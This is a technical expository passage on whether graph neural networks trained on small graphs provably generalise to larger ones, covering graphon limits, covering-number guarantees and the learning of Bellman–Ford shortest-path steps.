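To extend a guarantee from small graphs to large ones, a theorem needs a rule that generates both in the same way. It can then use size transferability, which *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes from size generalisation. Transferability concerns how much the outputs of one fixed network differ between graphs of different sizes, whether or not those outputs are correct. But if neither the outputs nor the correct answers change much with size, a network with low error on small graphs also has low error on large ones.

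The usual rule is a graphon, a symmetric function W(x, y) that gives the probability of an edge between nodes at positions x and y, where positions are numbers between 0 and 1. Sampling a graph with n nodes means giving each node a random position, then joining each pair with the probability W gives for their positions.

Suppose a graphon W has two groups, one at positions below ½ and the other above, and equals 0.8 within a group and 0.2 between groups. In a sample of any size, each group has about half of the nodes, and each node is joined to about half of the others. The sampling is also consistent across sizes, so choosing 20 nodes at random from a 20,000-node sample and keeping the edges between them is equivalent to sampling a 20-node graph directly.

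If every node starts with the value 1 and adds up its neighbours' values, the result is about 10 in the small graph and 10,000 in the large one. A layer that uses the normalised sum divides this total by the number of nodes. The result is then about 0.5 in both graphs, with a typical deviation of 0.11 at 20 nodes and 0.0035 at 20,000. As the sampled graphs grow, the normalised sum approaches a value determined by the graphon.

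### Compatibility and continuity

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a general theory with two conditions. The first, compatibility, requires a network to treat certain small and large inputs as the same object. For graphs, the large input contains the same number of copies of every node in the small one, and two copies are joined whenever their originals are. A compatible network gives each copy the same output as its original.

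Doubling the nodes of a triangle produces a six-node graph in which every node has four neighbours instead of two. Adding 1 for each neighbour then gives 4 instead of 2, so a plain sum isn't compatible. The normalised sum, which divides by the number of nodes, is compatible because it stays at 2/3. Compatibility therefore excludes the earlier counterexample with the extra term c · ReLU(degree − D), because the degree grows when nodes are copied. A similar term based on the share of nodes that are neighbours would be compatible, but this share hardly changes between small and large samples from one graphon.

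The second condition is continuity, which means that similar inputs must have similar outputs, even if the inputs differ in size. This requires a distance between graphs, and a common choice is the cut distance. For two graphs with n nodes each, every node in one graph is matched to a node in the other. For any two groups of nodes, the difference between the number of edges joining them in each graph is then divided by n². The cut distance is the largest such value, using the matching that makes this largest value as small as possible. Graphs of different sizes can be compared by first copying their nodes until both graphs are equally large.

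If a network meets both conditions, it extends to a continuous function on the limits. Its outputs on a small and a large graph sampled from the same graphon are then both close to its output on that graphon, and so to each other.

Whether a network passes depends on which inputs count as the same object. Levin and colleagues show this for networks that apply one function to each element of a set of numbers or vectors, aggregate the results and apply a second function to the aggregate.

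| Aggregation | Adding zeros to the set | Copying every element equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Passes, if a zero contributes nothing | Fails: the output changes |
| Mean | Fails: the output changes | Passes |
| Maximum | Fails: the output changes | Compatible, but continuous only if distance means the largest difference at any element |

The last entry matters for shortest paths because computing them involves taking minimums, and a minimum behaves like a maximum with the signs reversed. If one set has n values that are all 100, and another is the same except that one value is 5, the average difference between them is 95/n. This approaches zero as n grows, but the minimums remain 100 and 5. So a minimum is not continuous when distance is an average over elements.

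Levin and colleagues also found that the best aggregation depended on the task. They trained networks on sets of 20 points to find the distance from the origin to the farthest point, and tested them on sets of up to 200. Maximum aggregation did best, followed by the mean, while the outputs of the network that used the sum grew far too large. The mean did best when the task was to estimate statistical properties of the distribution from which a set was drawn.

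For message-passing networks, their theorem requires normalised-sum aggregation, messages that equal the edge weight times a function of the neighbour's value, and bounded Lipschitz constants for the functions in the network. Invariant graph networks, which operate on the whole matrix of edge values, fail even after rescaling because one of their operations keeps the diagonal of the matrix and sets everything else to zero. When each node has two copies, a diagonal entry should become a two-by-two block of equal numbers, but this operation keeps only the diagonal of the block.

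Levin and colleagues removed the operations that violate the two conditions and called the result a continuous GGNN (generalizable graph neural network). They trained it and three other networks on 50-node graphs to compute a weighted density of triangles at each node, then tested them on graphs of up to 2,000 nodes. The continuous GGNN had the lowest error on large graphs, while the outputs of the rescaled invariant graph network diverged. A simpler message-passing network provably transfers, so its outputs stay stable as graphs grow, but it also did poorly because it cannot express the task well enough.

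### A bound and its rate

The size-generalisation bound of Levin and colleagues applies to T training graphs, each a sample of size n from a randomly chosen limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average training loss differs from the expected loss on the limits by at most

c · ( a(T) + s(n) ) + B · √( 2 log 2 · a(T)² + 2 log(1/δ) / T ).

Here B is the maximum loss and c combines the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network. The term a(T) goes to zero as the number of training graphs grows, but more slowly if the covering number of the inputs or the labels is large. The term s(n) is the average distance between a sample of size n and its limit, counting both the graph and its labels. By the same argument, testing on finite graphs of size n′ adds c · s(n′) to the bound.

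More training graphs of the same size reduce a(T) but leave s(n) unchanged, so the bound goes to zero only if the training graphs also get larger. For graphs sampled at random from a graphon, the rate for message-passing networks is (log n)^(−1/4), up to a constant. This expression is 0.71 at 50 nodes and 0.60 at 2,000, and it reaches half its 50-node value at 50¹⁶ nodes, or about 10²⁷. If the graphon is smooth and the node positions are evenly spaced instead of random, the outputs on graphs of sizes n and n′ differ by at most a constant times 1/n + 1/n′.

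These are upper limits, and the actual error can fall much faster. Levin and Chandrasekaran prove a rate of 1/n for fixed-degree polynomial functions whose values don't change under copying, including some graph neural networks. They also show when a common rate exists for all functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The space of all inputs and their limits must be compact, which essentially means that for any distance, however small, some finite set of examples has a member within that distance of every input. In that case, the largest error on inputs of any size exceeds the largest error on inputs up to size n by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it requires accuracy on every input up to size n, not just on a training sample.

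### Does the Bellman–Ford step fit?

The K-step distance passes the copying test. If every node, including the source, has two copies, each candidate appears twice in the minimum, which doesn't change its value, so every copy has the same distance as its original.

It fails the continuity test for the cut distance. For example, a graph may have two groups of 1,000 nodes, with an edge of weight 1 between every two nodes in the same group and no edges between the groups. If the source is in the first group, every node in the second has the value β. With K = 3, adding one edge of weight 1 between the groups changes each of these values to at most 3. The new edge changes only two of the four million entries in the adjacency matrix, a share that goes to zero as the groups grow. A network that is continuous in the cut distance must therefore give nearly the same outputs on both graphs at most nodes,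 although the correct answers differ by at least β − 3 at half of all nodes.

The mark on the source has the same problem because it changes the starting value of only one of the n nodes, which barely affects an average over nodes when n is large. A graphon with node values can represent a fixed share of all nodes as sources, but not exactly one source.

Edge weights cause a further mismatch. In the matrices that Levin and colleagues use, a missing edge has the value 0, so an edge of weight 0.001 is almost the same as no edge, but in a shortest-path problem such an edge is almost the best possible. The Bellman–Ford step also adds the edge weight to the neighbour's value and then takes a minimum, whereas their theorem for message-passing networks requires a product instead of the addition and a normalised sum instead of the minimum.

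Using the largest single difference as the distance would make the minimum continuous, but the term a(T) in the bound would no longer go to zero. Two unweighted graphs would be at distance 1 unless relabelling and copying nodes could make them identical. Infinitely many unweighted graphs differ in this way, so no finite set of examples would come close to all of them.

Even when a common source exists, the correct answers may depend on graph size. Suppose every pair of nodes has an edge with a random weight between 0 and 1. The average two-step distance from the source to another node falls from about 0.16 with 50 nodes to 0.028 with 2,000, and tends to 0 as the graph grows, because a larger graph has more routes. A network that always outputs 0 therefore has an average error that also tends to 0, even though it has learned nothing about shortest paths.

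### Sparse graphs

A graph is sparse if its nodes have few neighbours compared with the number of nodes, as in a road network. In a square grid of a million nodes, each node has at most four neighbours, so a normalised sum adds at most four messages and divides the total by a million. Amran, Gilat and Levie (2026), in *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs*, note that a network using normalised sums gives roughly the same output on all sparse graphs. A plain sum works on sparse graphs but grows without limit on dense ones.

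They solve this by representing each graph as an operator that turns the values at all nodes into the aggregated values. If the size of the operator's effect is bounded, the space of these operators is compact and includes both sparse and dense graphs of all sizes. They prove that the gap between training error and expected error goes to zero as the number of training graphs grows. They cannot say how fast, because the covering number is finite but they have no bound on it.

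The theory requires a linear aggregation, meaning that aggregating the sum of two lists of values gives the sum of the two results. Taking the minimum isn't linear, because the pairs (0, 5) and (5, 0) each have a minimum of 0, but their element-by-element sum, (5, 5), has a minimum of 5.

Another approach compares the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen nodes. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2026) gives the standard definition of local convergence: for every fixed radius, the distribution of the neighbourhood around a randomly chosen node approaches a limit as the graphs grow. Grids converge locally because the border affects a smaller share of nodes in larger grids. The neighbourhood within two edges of a node is not cut off by the border for 36 per cent of nodes in a 10-by-10 grid and over 99 per cent in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid.

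*On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025) uses a weaker version of local convergence that compares only the colours from colour refinement. This suits message-passing networks because they cannot distinguish more than these colours do. Under local convergence, the proportions of d-patterns converge as the graphs grow. But sparse random graphs, unlike dense ones, have no known universal type of limit, so a result for one model need not apply to another.

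For shortest paths from a single source, a random node is also a poor test of the network. In the million-node grid, only 13 nodes lie within two edges of a source near the middle, including the source. A network that outputs β everywhere is therefore correct for K = 2 at all but those 13 nodes.

### The rare bad graph

An average error of 0.01 per graph still allows an error of 10 on one graph in a thousand. The bound of Levin and colleagues also assumes a loss with a maximum value. Distances have no natural maximum, so the loss has to cap large errors, and an error of a million then counts the same as an error at the cap.

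The source may also almost never produce the difficult cases. In a 1,000-node sample from the two-group graphon, a route of at most two edges almost certainly joins every pair of nodes. A test on such samples would therefore almost never require a route of ten edges, however many graphs it included. A long chain is possible, but so unlikely that failing on it has no measurable effect on the average.

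Average-case and worst-case results differ on the triangle task. Earlier work had proved that common graph neural networks cannot express triangle densities in general. They fail, for example, on a six-node ring and two separate triangles, which colour refinement cannot tell apart. Levin and colleagues nevertheless obtained good results on random graphs. They explain that their tests measure average performance, while the impossibility proofs concern the worst case.

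## Proofs that cover the space of inputs with training examples

A worst-case guarantee must hold even for rare graphs, so the training set has to include an example close to every input in the class. Wittig and colleagues prove a general theorem that requires such a training set and a limit on how fast the network's output and the correct answer can change from one input to another. Neither requirement is specific to shortest paths.

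### From a training example to every input

The theorem uses a measure of distance between inputs. A set of training examples is a cover of radius r if every input lies within distance r of at least one example, and the covering number is the size of the smallest such set. For example, if the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 10, the ten numbers 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 form a cover of radius 0.5. Each number covers a stretch of length 1, so at least ten are needed and the covering number is 10.

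Let B be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the correct answer, so that the answer changes by at most B per unit of distance. The network needs a similar limit. Its exact Lipschitz constant is often too hard to compute, so the theorem uses a Lipschitz certificate, an upper bound that anyone can calculate from the weights. For an ordinary ReLU network, the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices is a certificate. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.)

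A certificate can be much higher than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs 0 for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But its weight matrices, a column with entries 1 and 1 and a row with entries 1 and −1, each have spectral norm √2, so the certificate is √2 × √2 = 2.

With C for the network's certificate, the loss is

penalised loss = training error + η · ReLU(C − B).

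The penalty is zero when C is at most B and proportional to C − B otherwise. A network that fits the data perfectly and has a low enough certificate therefore has a penalised loss of zero.

Write f(x) for the network's output at an input x and f\*(x) for the correct answer. Take any x, and let xᵢ be a training example within distance r of it. Going from f(x) to f\*(x) by way of the training example gives

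|f(x) − f\*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ)| + |f\*(xᵢ) − f\*(x)|.

The first term is the change in the network's output between x and the example, which is at most C·r. The last term is the change in the correct answer over the same distance, at most B·r. The middle term is the network's error on a single training example. Training controls only the average error over N examples, and in the worst case the other N − 1 errors are zero and this one accounts for the whole average. The middle term can therefore be as large as N times the training error. Since the penalty is never negative, the training error is at most the penalised loss, and so

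error at x ≤ (C + B)·r + N · (penalised loss).

The right-hand side is the same for every x, so the bound is a worst-case guarantee.

In the example with the numbers from 0 to 10, suppose the correct answer is x itself and the network's certificate is 1. If the network fits all ten training examples exactly, its error is at most (1 + 1) · 0.5 = 1 anywhere in the range. This rules out the versions of the earlier cut-off counterexample that make larger errors. A network that outputs 8 for every input above 8 doesn't fit the examples, because it is off by 0.5 at 8.5 and by 1.5 at 9.5, an average training error of 0.2. A network that cuts off at 9.5 does fit them, and its largest error is 0.5, at 10.

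### How low the loss has to be

To guarantee an error below ε, the formal theorem sets the radius at

r = ε / (6(1 + B))

and takes a smallest possible cover of that radius, with N examples, as the training set. The error is then below ε at every input if the penalised loss is below both

ε / (3N) and η·ε / (6(1 + B)).

The first threshold keeps the middle term of the inequality below ε/3. The second limits the penalty, which keeps the certificate below B + r. The total error is then below (2B + r)·r + ε/3, which is less than ε when ε is less than 1. The target's Lipschitz constant must also be at most B, and networks with certificates of at most B must be able to approximate the target as closely as desired.

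For B = 3 and ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.1/24, or about 0.004. If the cover has a million examples, the penalised loss has to be below 0.1/3,000,000, or about 0.00000003. The error bound is then 0.058, which is below ε, so the constants leave some room, but the loss would still have to be tiny without it. Standard single-precision arithmetic can round a number between 1 and 2 by up to 0.00000006, so with outputs of that size, rounding alone could keep the loss above the threshold.

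The size of the penalty matters much less here. The second threshold is about 0.004·η, which is the stricter of the two only if η is below 0.000008. A weak penalty does more harm when the loss is higher. With η = 0.001 and a penalised loss of 0.01, the certificate could exceed B by 10, and the first term of the inequality would grow accordingly.

The factor N appears only because the training error is an average. If the largest error on any training example were below ε/3, the same argument would work with a threshold of about 0.033, whatever the size of the cover. The training set would still have to be a cover, which is the harder requirement to meet for graphs.

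### Why graphs of every size can have a finite cover

A finite cover of infinitely many graphs is impossible if the distance is the largest single difference between two whole graphs. Wittig and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only what a network with a fixed number of layers, L, can use. Each input is a graph and one of its nodes. The network's output at that node depends on the node's computation tree, which consists of the node's starting value, its neighbours' values and the weights of the connecting edges, the same for the neighbours' neighbours, and so on to depth L.

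With minimum aggregation, repetition within this tree makes no difference. A node with three identical neighbours is at distance 0 from a node with three million such neighbours if the rest of their trees are the same, so either node can replace the other in the training set.

The formal statement has these assumptions:

- The number of layers L is fixed.
- All starting values lie within a fixed range, and so do all edge weights. The range of edge weights includes its end points and, in the main statement, contains only positive numbers.
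- Every node has at least one neighbour.
- The functions inside each layer have finite Lipschitz constants and a bounded output when their input is zero.

The number of nodes and the number of neighbours per node have no limit.

For minimum and maximum aggregation, the distance between two nodes is defined layer by layer. With no layers, it is the difference between their starting values. Each layer adds the Hausdorff distance between their sets of neighbours, where each neighbour is paired with the weight of its edge. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any element of either set to the nearest element of the other.

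Suppose one node has two neighbours, one with value 0 and an edge of weight 2, the other with value 5 and an edge of weight 1. Another node has a thousand neighbours, 500 with value 0 and an edge of weight 2.1, and 500 with value 5 and an edge of weight 1. Each neighbour of either node has a counterpart at most 0.1 away among the other node's neighbours, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of neighbours is 0.1. If both nodes start at β, a Bellman–Ford step gives them values of 2 and 2.1, which also differ by 0.1.

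When two nodes each take the minimum of their neighbours' messages, the results differ by at most the Hausdorff distance between their sets of neighbours times the Lipschitz constant of the message function. The second node has a neighbour within the Hausdorff distance of the one that sends the first node its smallest message, and that neighbour's message can be larger by at most this bound. The second minimum therefore exceeds the first by at most the same amount, and swapping the nodes gives the same limit in the other direction. In a Bellman–Ford step, the message is the neighbour's value plus the edge weight, so it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Taking the minimum doesn't increase this, and neither does repeating the step. The K-step distance therefore has B = 1 for every K, and the theorem's radius for it is ε/12.

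The same reasoning shows that every network with minimum aggregation has a Lipschitz constant that depends on its layers but not on the size of the graph. Wittig and colleagues believe they are the first to prove this property explicitly for networks with minimum or maximum aggregation.

A finite cover exists at every radius because the space being covered is compact. A closed range of numbers is compact. By a corollary of Blaschke's selection theorem, the closed subsets of a compact space also form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance. So do the pairs of elements from two compact spaces, under a suitable distance. If node values and edge weights are bounded, L rounds of forming sets and pairs therefore produce a compact space.

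The fixed ranges limit which larger graphs the theorem covers, because a test graph cannot have longer edges than the assumed range allows. For example, if no edge weight can exceed 10, a route of three edges can be no longer than 30, and the theorem guarantees nothing for a graph with an edge of weight 50.

### Which aggregations qualify

Different aggregations need different distances, because a single unusual neighbour among many can change a minimum completely but barely affects a mean.

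| Aggregation | What the distance compares at each layer | Finite cover without a limit on neighbours? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum or maximum | Which kinds of neighbour occur | Yes |
| Mean | The weighted share of each kind among the neighbours | Yes |
| Normalised sum | The weighted number of each kind, divided by the number of nodes in the graph | Yes |
| Plain sum | The number of neighbours of each kind | No |

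For the mean and the normalised sum, Wittig and colleagues use the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, which essentially measures how much weight has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of neighbours into another. If a thousand neighbours all have the value 1 and one of them changes to 0, this distance is 0.001 for the mean, while the Hausdorff distance is 1. The proof treats each aggregation separately, but adding the distances together extends it to networks that combine several aggregations.

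The plain sum fails because it can count a node's neighbours. Suppose that, under some distance, this count (the node's degree) has a finite Lipschitz constant, say 5, so it changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. A training example with covering radius r then covers only inputs whose degree is within 5r of its own. Any node whose degree is more than 5r above the largest in a finite training set therefore lies outside the cover. Such nodes always exist, because in a complete graph, where every node has an edge to every other, the degree is one less than the number of nodes and so has no upper limit as the graph grows.

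Wittig and colleagues prove this in a lemma for every choice of distance and every finite Lipschitz constant. The lemma also holds for any class of networks that can imitate colour refinement on graphs of all sizes, since the first round of colour refinement already separates nodes by degree. It shows that this method of proof cannot be used for such networks unless the degrees have an upper limit, but it does not prove that the networks cannot learn.

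### How many examples a cover needs

A finite covering number can still be far too large to be useful. For a single layer with minimum aggregation, dividing the ranges of node values and edge weights into ten intervals each gives a grid of 100 cells. Each neighbour falls into one cell, according to its value and the weight of its edge. Only the set of occupied cells matters at this resolution, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 10³⁰. One star-shaped graph for each set, with a neighbour at the centre of every occupied cell, covers all possible neighbourhoods. Including the node's own starting value, which also falls into one of ten intervals, multiplies the number of graphs by ten.

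This grid is crude. If values and weights both range from 0 to 1, the radius of about 0.004 from the example above requires 240 intervals for each, which gives 57,600 cells. The number of sets is 2⁵⁷⁶⁰⁰, which has more than 17,000 digits. With that many examples, the permitted loss would be far smaller than the smallest positive number a computer normally stores.

A second layer makes the number of cases far larger, because neighbours now also count as different if their own neighbours differ. On the coarse grid, a neighbour has ten possible intervals for its value, about 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets for its neighbourhood and ten possible intervals for its edge weight, which makes about 10³² kinds of neighbour. There are about 2 to the power 10³² sets of these, a number with more than 10³¹ digits.

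These figures are upper bounds. Many of the sets cannot occur in a real graph, since each neighbour of a node has that node among its own neighbours. The cover must also be fine enough for every network and target with the given Lipschitz constants, and a particular algorithm may need far fewer examples. For instance, the Bellman–Ford step depends only on the smallest sum of value and weight, and most of the sets differ in ways that don't affect it.

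The training graphs may also be large. On the coarse grid, a one-layer cover can consist of stars with at most 101 nodes. For two layers, the same construction could require a node with a neighbour of each of the 10³² kinds. The theorem guarantees that finitely many training graphs are enough for graphs of any size, but it doesn't guarantee that the largest training graph is small enough to be practical.

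Statistical bounds that rely on covers have the same problem. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* calls the covering number in one of its theorems "enormous" and the resulting bound "astronomically slow". It also gives a version of the theorem for networks that first reduce each graph to P summary numbers, all within a fixed interval. If the interval has length 10 and the radius is 0.1, the bound on the covering number is 100 to the power P, so three summaries need at most a million examples and ten need up to 10²⁰. However, these networks can use only the information that the summaries retain.

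*Learning Graded Sparse Mechanisms* (2026) reviews several such theorems and finds that the covering number of a graph space is extremely large wherever it is known, so nobody reports the values of these bounds on benchmarks. Earlier work obtained useful values by counting only the classes of graphs that colour refinement distinguishes in a dataset. This count can be small, but it describes that dataset, not all graphs of every size.

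### Knapsack and other problems

Because the theorem requires only a finite cover and limited Lipschitz constants, it applies to any algorithm that a suitable network can imitate in a fixed number of layers. Wittig and colleagues mention two variants of Bellman–Ford, which find the widest path and the most reliable path, and a truncated version of PageRank, which scores nodes by their connections. Their most detailed example outside graph problems is the 0–1 knapsack problem. Each item has a value and a whole-number weight, and the goal is to choose the most valuable selection whose total weight stays within a capacity S.

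A standard construction turns this into a shortest-path problem. Each node (i, j) represents having considered the first i items and packed a total weight of j. From every node, an edge of weight 0 leads to the state in which the next item is left out. If the item still fits, a second edge, weighted by minus the item's value, leads to the state in which it is packed. After the last item, edges of weight 0 lead to a common end node. The length of the shortest path from (0, 0) to the end node is then minus the best total value.

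Suppose three items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5, and the capacity is 5. The best selection is the first two items. Its route runs through (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 5), and its four edges have weights −3, −4, 0 and 0, so the length is −7 and the best value is 7. The graph has 25 nodes. If the capacity were a million, the graph would have about four million nodes and the end node would have about a million incoming edges, but every route would still have four edges. A network with minimum aggregation and a fixed number of layers can therefore solve the three-item problem at any capacity, and by the theorem it can learn to do so from finitely many examples.

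The number of items has to stay bounded, because each additional item adds an edge to the routes and so requires another layer. This is a serious restriction, because the standard algorithm is valuable mainly when there are many items. Three items allow only eight selections at any capacity, so checking them all is easy without a graph. For a hundred items, the network would need about a hundred layers and a separate, much larger cover.

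The knapsack graph also doesn't quite match the formal assumptions, which require undirected graphs with positive edge weights. The proof for minimum and maximum aggregation allows zero and negative edge weights as long as the weights come from a closed, bounded set, so the items' values need an upper limit. One-way edges should also work, since the proof uses only which nodes send messages to each node, but Wittig and colleagues don't spell out this case. They expect the same reasoning to work for other dynamic programming problems, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list or the fewest edits that turn one string into another.

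*Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to uniform facility location, a problem with no known efficient exact algorithm. The task is to choose which sites to open so that the total cost is as low as possible. Each open site adds the same fixed cost, and each customer adds their distance to the nearest open site. The proof uses a normalised sum, a finite cover and a penalised loss to show that a low loss on the covering set keeps the outputs within ε of the target values on every instance in the class. The guarantee is about matching those targets, so the quality of the solution depends on how good they are.

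### Targets that need steep networks

The assumption about certificates requires that networks with certificates of at most B can come arbitrarily close to the correct answer. A correct answer with a Lipschitz constant of at most B doesn't guarantee this, even if some networks come arbitrarily close to it, because a network's certificate can far exceed its true constant, as in the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). If every accurate network had a certificate above B, the penalty would push training away from all of them.

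When the network can compute the target exactly, as with K Bellman–Ford steps and minimum aggregation, the certificate of the exact solution can serve as B. For other targets, Wittig and colleagues say a useful B is difficult to obtain with standard feedforward networks. They point to designs from robustness research, including a type of residual network, that constrain the weights so that the Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1. Such networks can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a bounded range.

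A more general version of the theorem drops the fixed limit. For each accuracy, it uses the lowest certificate at which some network reaches that accuracy, and this number may grow as the accuracy improves. If it does, the training set has to become finer both because the permitted error is smaller and because the networks are steeper.

The square root of x between 0 and 1 is an example, since it becomes infinitely steep at 0. A function whose slope never exceeds s can get within 1/(8s) of it, but no closer. For ε = 0.1, the general theorem requires some network to be within 0.025 of the target, which takes a slope of 5. For ε = 0.01, it takes a slope of 50. If the certificates equal these slopes and the penalty term is negligible, the cover needs about 220 examples for ε = 0.1 and about 20,200 for ε = 0.01. If the limit on the slope were fixed, making the error ten times smaller would take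 only ten times as many examples.

A jump in the correct answer is even worse, because any continuous function will be wrong by at least half the jump's height somewhere near the jump. Shortest-path lengths don't jump when edge weights change slightly, but the next neighbour on the shortest route can change abruptly whenever two routes are almost equally long.

### Finding the examples, and the cost of a gap

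The theorem shows that a suitable training set exists, but not how to construct one in practice. Doing so may require computing a cover under a distance between computation trees, which Wittig and colleagues say could take a lot of computation. They suggest that future work look for random sampling methods that produce a good training set with high probability.

If training examples are drawn at random, at least one must fall in every region of the cover. With a million equally likely regions, this takes about 14 million examples on average. The factor N in the inequality then rises to 14 million, and the permitted loss falls accordingly. But regions are rarely equally likely. A region with a probability of one in a trillion would take about a trillion examples to reach on average, and a worst-case guarantee must cover that region too.

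If some region has no example, the guarantee weakens there but doesn't disappear. For an input at distance g from the nearest training example, the same three steps give

error ≤ (C + B)·g + N · (penalised loss).

With C = B = 1 and a perfect fit, the error is at most twice the distance to the nearest example. The error can reach this limit. Suppose the correct answer for input x is x, and the training examples cover only the range from 0 to 10. A network that outputs x up to 10 and 20 − x beyond it fits all the examples, and its output never changes by more than 1 per unit of input. At 15 it outputs 5, so its error is 10, which is twice the distance to the nearest example at 10.

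Without a limit on C, there would be no bound on the error in the gap, however small the training error. Enlarging the training set doesn't improve the guarantee if the new examples only repeat the same kinds of neighbourhood, but even one example in an empty region can improve it considerably.

Together, these conditions are sufficient for the guarantee, but an algorithm that violates them may still be learnable by another route. One condition is also necessary for the conclusion, namely that the correct answer is the same for any two inputs that the networks cannot tell apart. In the abstract on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wittig and colleagues wrote that they characterise "the necessary conditions" for learning, but the full paper has "sufficient conditions", which matches the theorem.

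Learning a specific algorithm can require less data than a general cover contains. For K Bellman–Ford steps, Wittig and colleagues replace the cover with K + 1 weighted paths by using the algorithm's structure and a different penalty.

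## Proof that short paths and a sparsity penalty force the Bellman–Ford step

A general cover needs so many examples because it has to exclude every wrong function of limited steepness. Far fewer are enough if the network can compute only a few kinds of function. Nerem and colleagues prove two theorems using this principle. In the first, the network has only five parameters. In the second, it can have any width, and a penalty on nonzero weights keeps the solution simple.

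### Eight paths for the five-number layer

The first theorem concerns the small layer described earlier, with message ReLU(p·h + q·w + c₁) and output ReLU(g·z + c₂), where z is the smallest message. The training set has eight graphs:

- Four consist of a single edge, with weight 2, 4, 6 or 8. The source starts at 0 and the other node at the placeholder β. The correct output at the other node is the edge weight.
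- Four are two-edge paths that start one step into the algorithm. The first edge has weight a, which is 10, 12, 14 or 16, and the second has weight 0. The three nodes start at 0, a and β, and the correct output at the last node is a.

Suppose the layer's output is within ε/20 of the correct value at every node of these eight graphs, for some ε between 0 and 1. Then at every node of every graph whose total edge weight is below β,

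(1 − ε)·d − ε ≤ output ≤ (1 + ε)·d + ε,

where d is the correct result of one Bellman–Ford step.

For ε = 0.1, the error at each training node has to stay below 0.005. The layer then outputs a number between 44.9 and 55.1 for a true distance of 50, even on a graph with a million nodes. An average error below 0.00025 is enough to keep every training node under the 0.005 limit, because the eight training graphs have only 20 nodes in total.

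The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU either outputs zero or leaves its input unchanged. On a single edge of weight a, the far node receives ReLU(q·a + c₁) from the source and ReLU(p·β + c₁) from itself. This leaves four cases:

1. The final ReLU outputs 0.
2. The node's own message is the smaller one, so the output depends on β but not on a.
3. The source's message is the smaller one, but its ReLU has cut it to zero. The output is ReLU(c₂), whatever a is.
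4. The source's message is the smaller one and is positive. The output is g·q·a + (g·c₁ + c₂).

The first case cannot occur, because every target is at least 2. The second and third each produce one fixed number for all four paths. The targets are 2 apart, so a fixed number can be close to only one of them, and each of these two cases covers at most one path. At least two of the four paths must therefore fall under the fourth case, where the output is a straight line in a.

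Two points determine a line, so if the layer fits both paths perfectly, the slope g·q is 1 and the constant g·c₁ + c₂ is 0. If both errors are below 0.005, the slope is within 0.005 of 1. A slope of 1.02, for example, would make the outputs for two weights that are 2 apart differ by 2.04 instead of 2, so at least one error would be 0.02 or more. The constant is within 0.05 of 0, because extending the line from a weight of at most 8 back to 0 multiplies the slope's error by at most 8.

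In the two-edge paths, the last node's incoming edge has weight 0 and its neighbour has the value a, so the fourth case becomes g·p·a + (g·c₁ + c₂). The same argument then shows that g·p is within 0.005 of 1.

The signs still have to be right. If g were negative, p and q would have to be negative too, and then the placeholder would always give the smallest message. All four single edges would fall under the second case, which can hold for only one of them. The constant c₁ cannot be clearly negative either. With a perfect fit, c₂ would then equal −g·c₁, a positive number, and the source would output this instead of 0. (The written proof uses an edge of weight 0 at this point, which is not among the eight graphs, but the source node of any of them serves just as well.)

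Once the products and the constant are confined to narrow ranges, the layer takes the minimum of almost exactly the right sums, regardless of the number of nodes or neighbours. The constants in the theorem are looser than necessary. With training errors below 0.005, the argument above puts the answer for a distance of 50 between 49.7 and 50.3.

### The main theorem

The first theorem needs no penalty because a network with only five parameters cannot contain a hidden extra term. In a wide network, each additional ReLU can bend the function at an input that no training graph reaches, and eight paths cannot cover all the resulting cases.

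The network in the main theorem has L message-passing layers, where L is at least K, the number of steps it has to learn. Each layer contains a message network and an update network, each with m layers of any width. The layer aggregates messages by taking the minimum in each coordinate, and the update network also receives the node's own previous value. The penalty is the number of nonzero weights and thresholds.

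With K = L = m = 2 and a width of 64, the network has about 29,000 trainable parameters. Its training set contains 18 graphs, the largest with six nodes.

| Training graphs for K = 2 | Number of graphs | Labelled nodes | What a good fit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge of weight 1 | 1 | 2 | No layer's update network is constant |
| A "ladder" with diagonal edges | 1 | 6 | At least two layers use both node values and edge weights |
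| A path with weights 1 and 0, one step into the algorithm | 1 | 3 | Node values count positively |
| Three-edge paths, one step into the algorithm | 15 | 60 | The remaining factors are close to 1 |

In the 15 three-edge paths, the first edge has weight 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other two edges have weights 0 and 0, 5 and 0, or 0 and 5. For general K, the paths have K + 1 edges, the first weight runs from 0 to 2K, and at most one later edge has a nonzero weight, which is 2K + 1.

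Let S = mL + mK + K, which is 10 in the example, and let N be the number of labelled nodes in a training set that contains all these graphs. The theorem requires

0 < ε < η < 1/(2·N·S).

If the penalised loss is then within ε of the lowest value that any setting of the weights can reach, the output at every node v of every graph with total edge weight below β satisfies

(1 − Nε)·d(v, K) ≤ output ≤ (1 + Nε)·d(v, K).

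In the example, N is 71, so η must be below 1/1,420, or about 0.0007. With η = 0.0005 and ε = 0.0001, the relative error is at most 0.71 per cent. For a two-step distance of 50, the network therefore outputs a number between 49.6 and 50.4, even though no distance in the training set is greater than 9.

In their COLT abstract, Nerem and colleagues leave out the constant in this bound, N, which grows quickly with K. The smallest permitted training set has 71 labelled nodes for K = 2, 153 for K = 3 and 2,799 for K = 10.

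### Why the network needs exactly S weights

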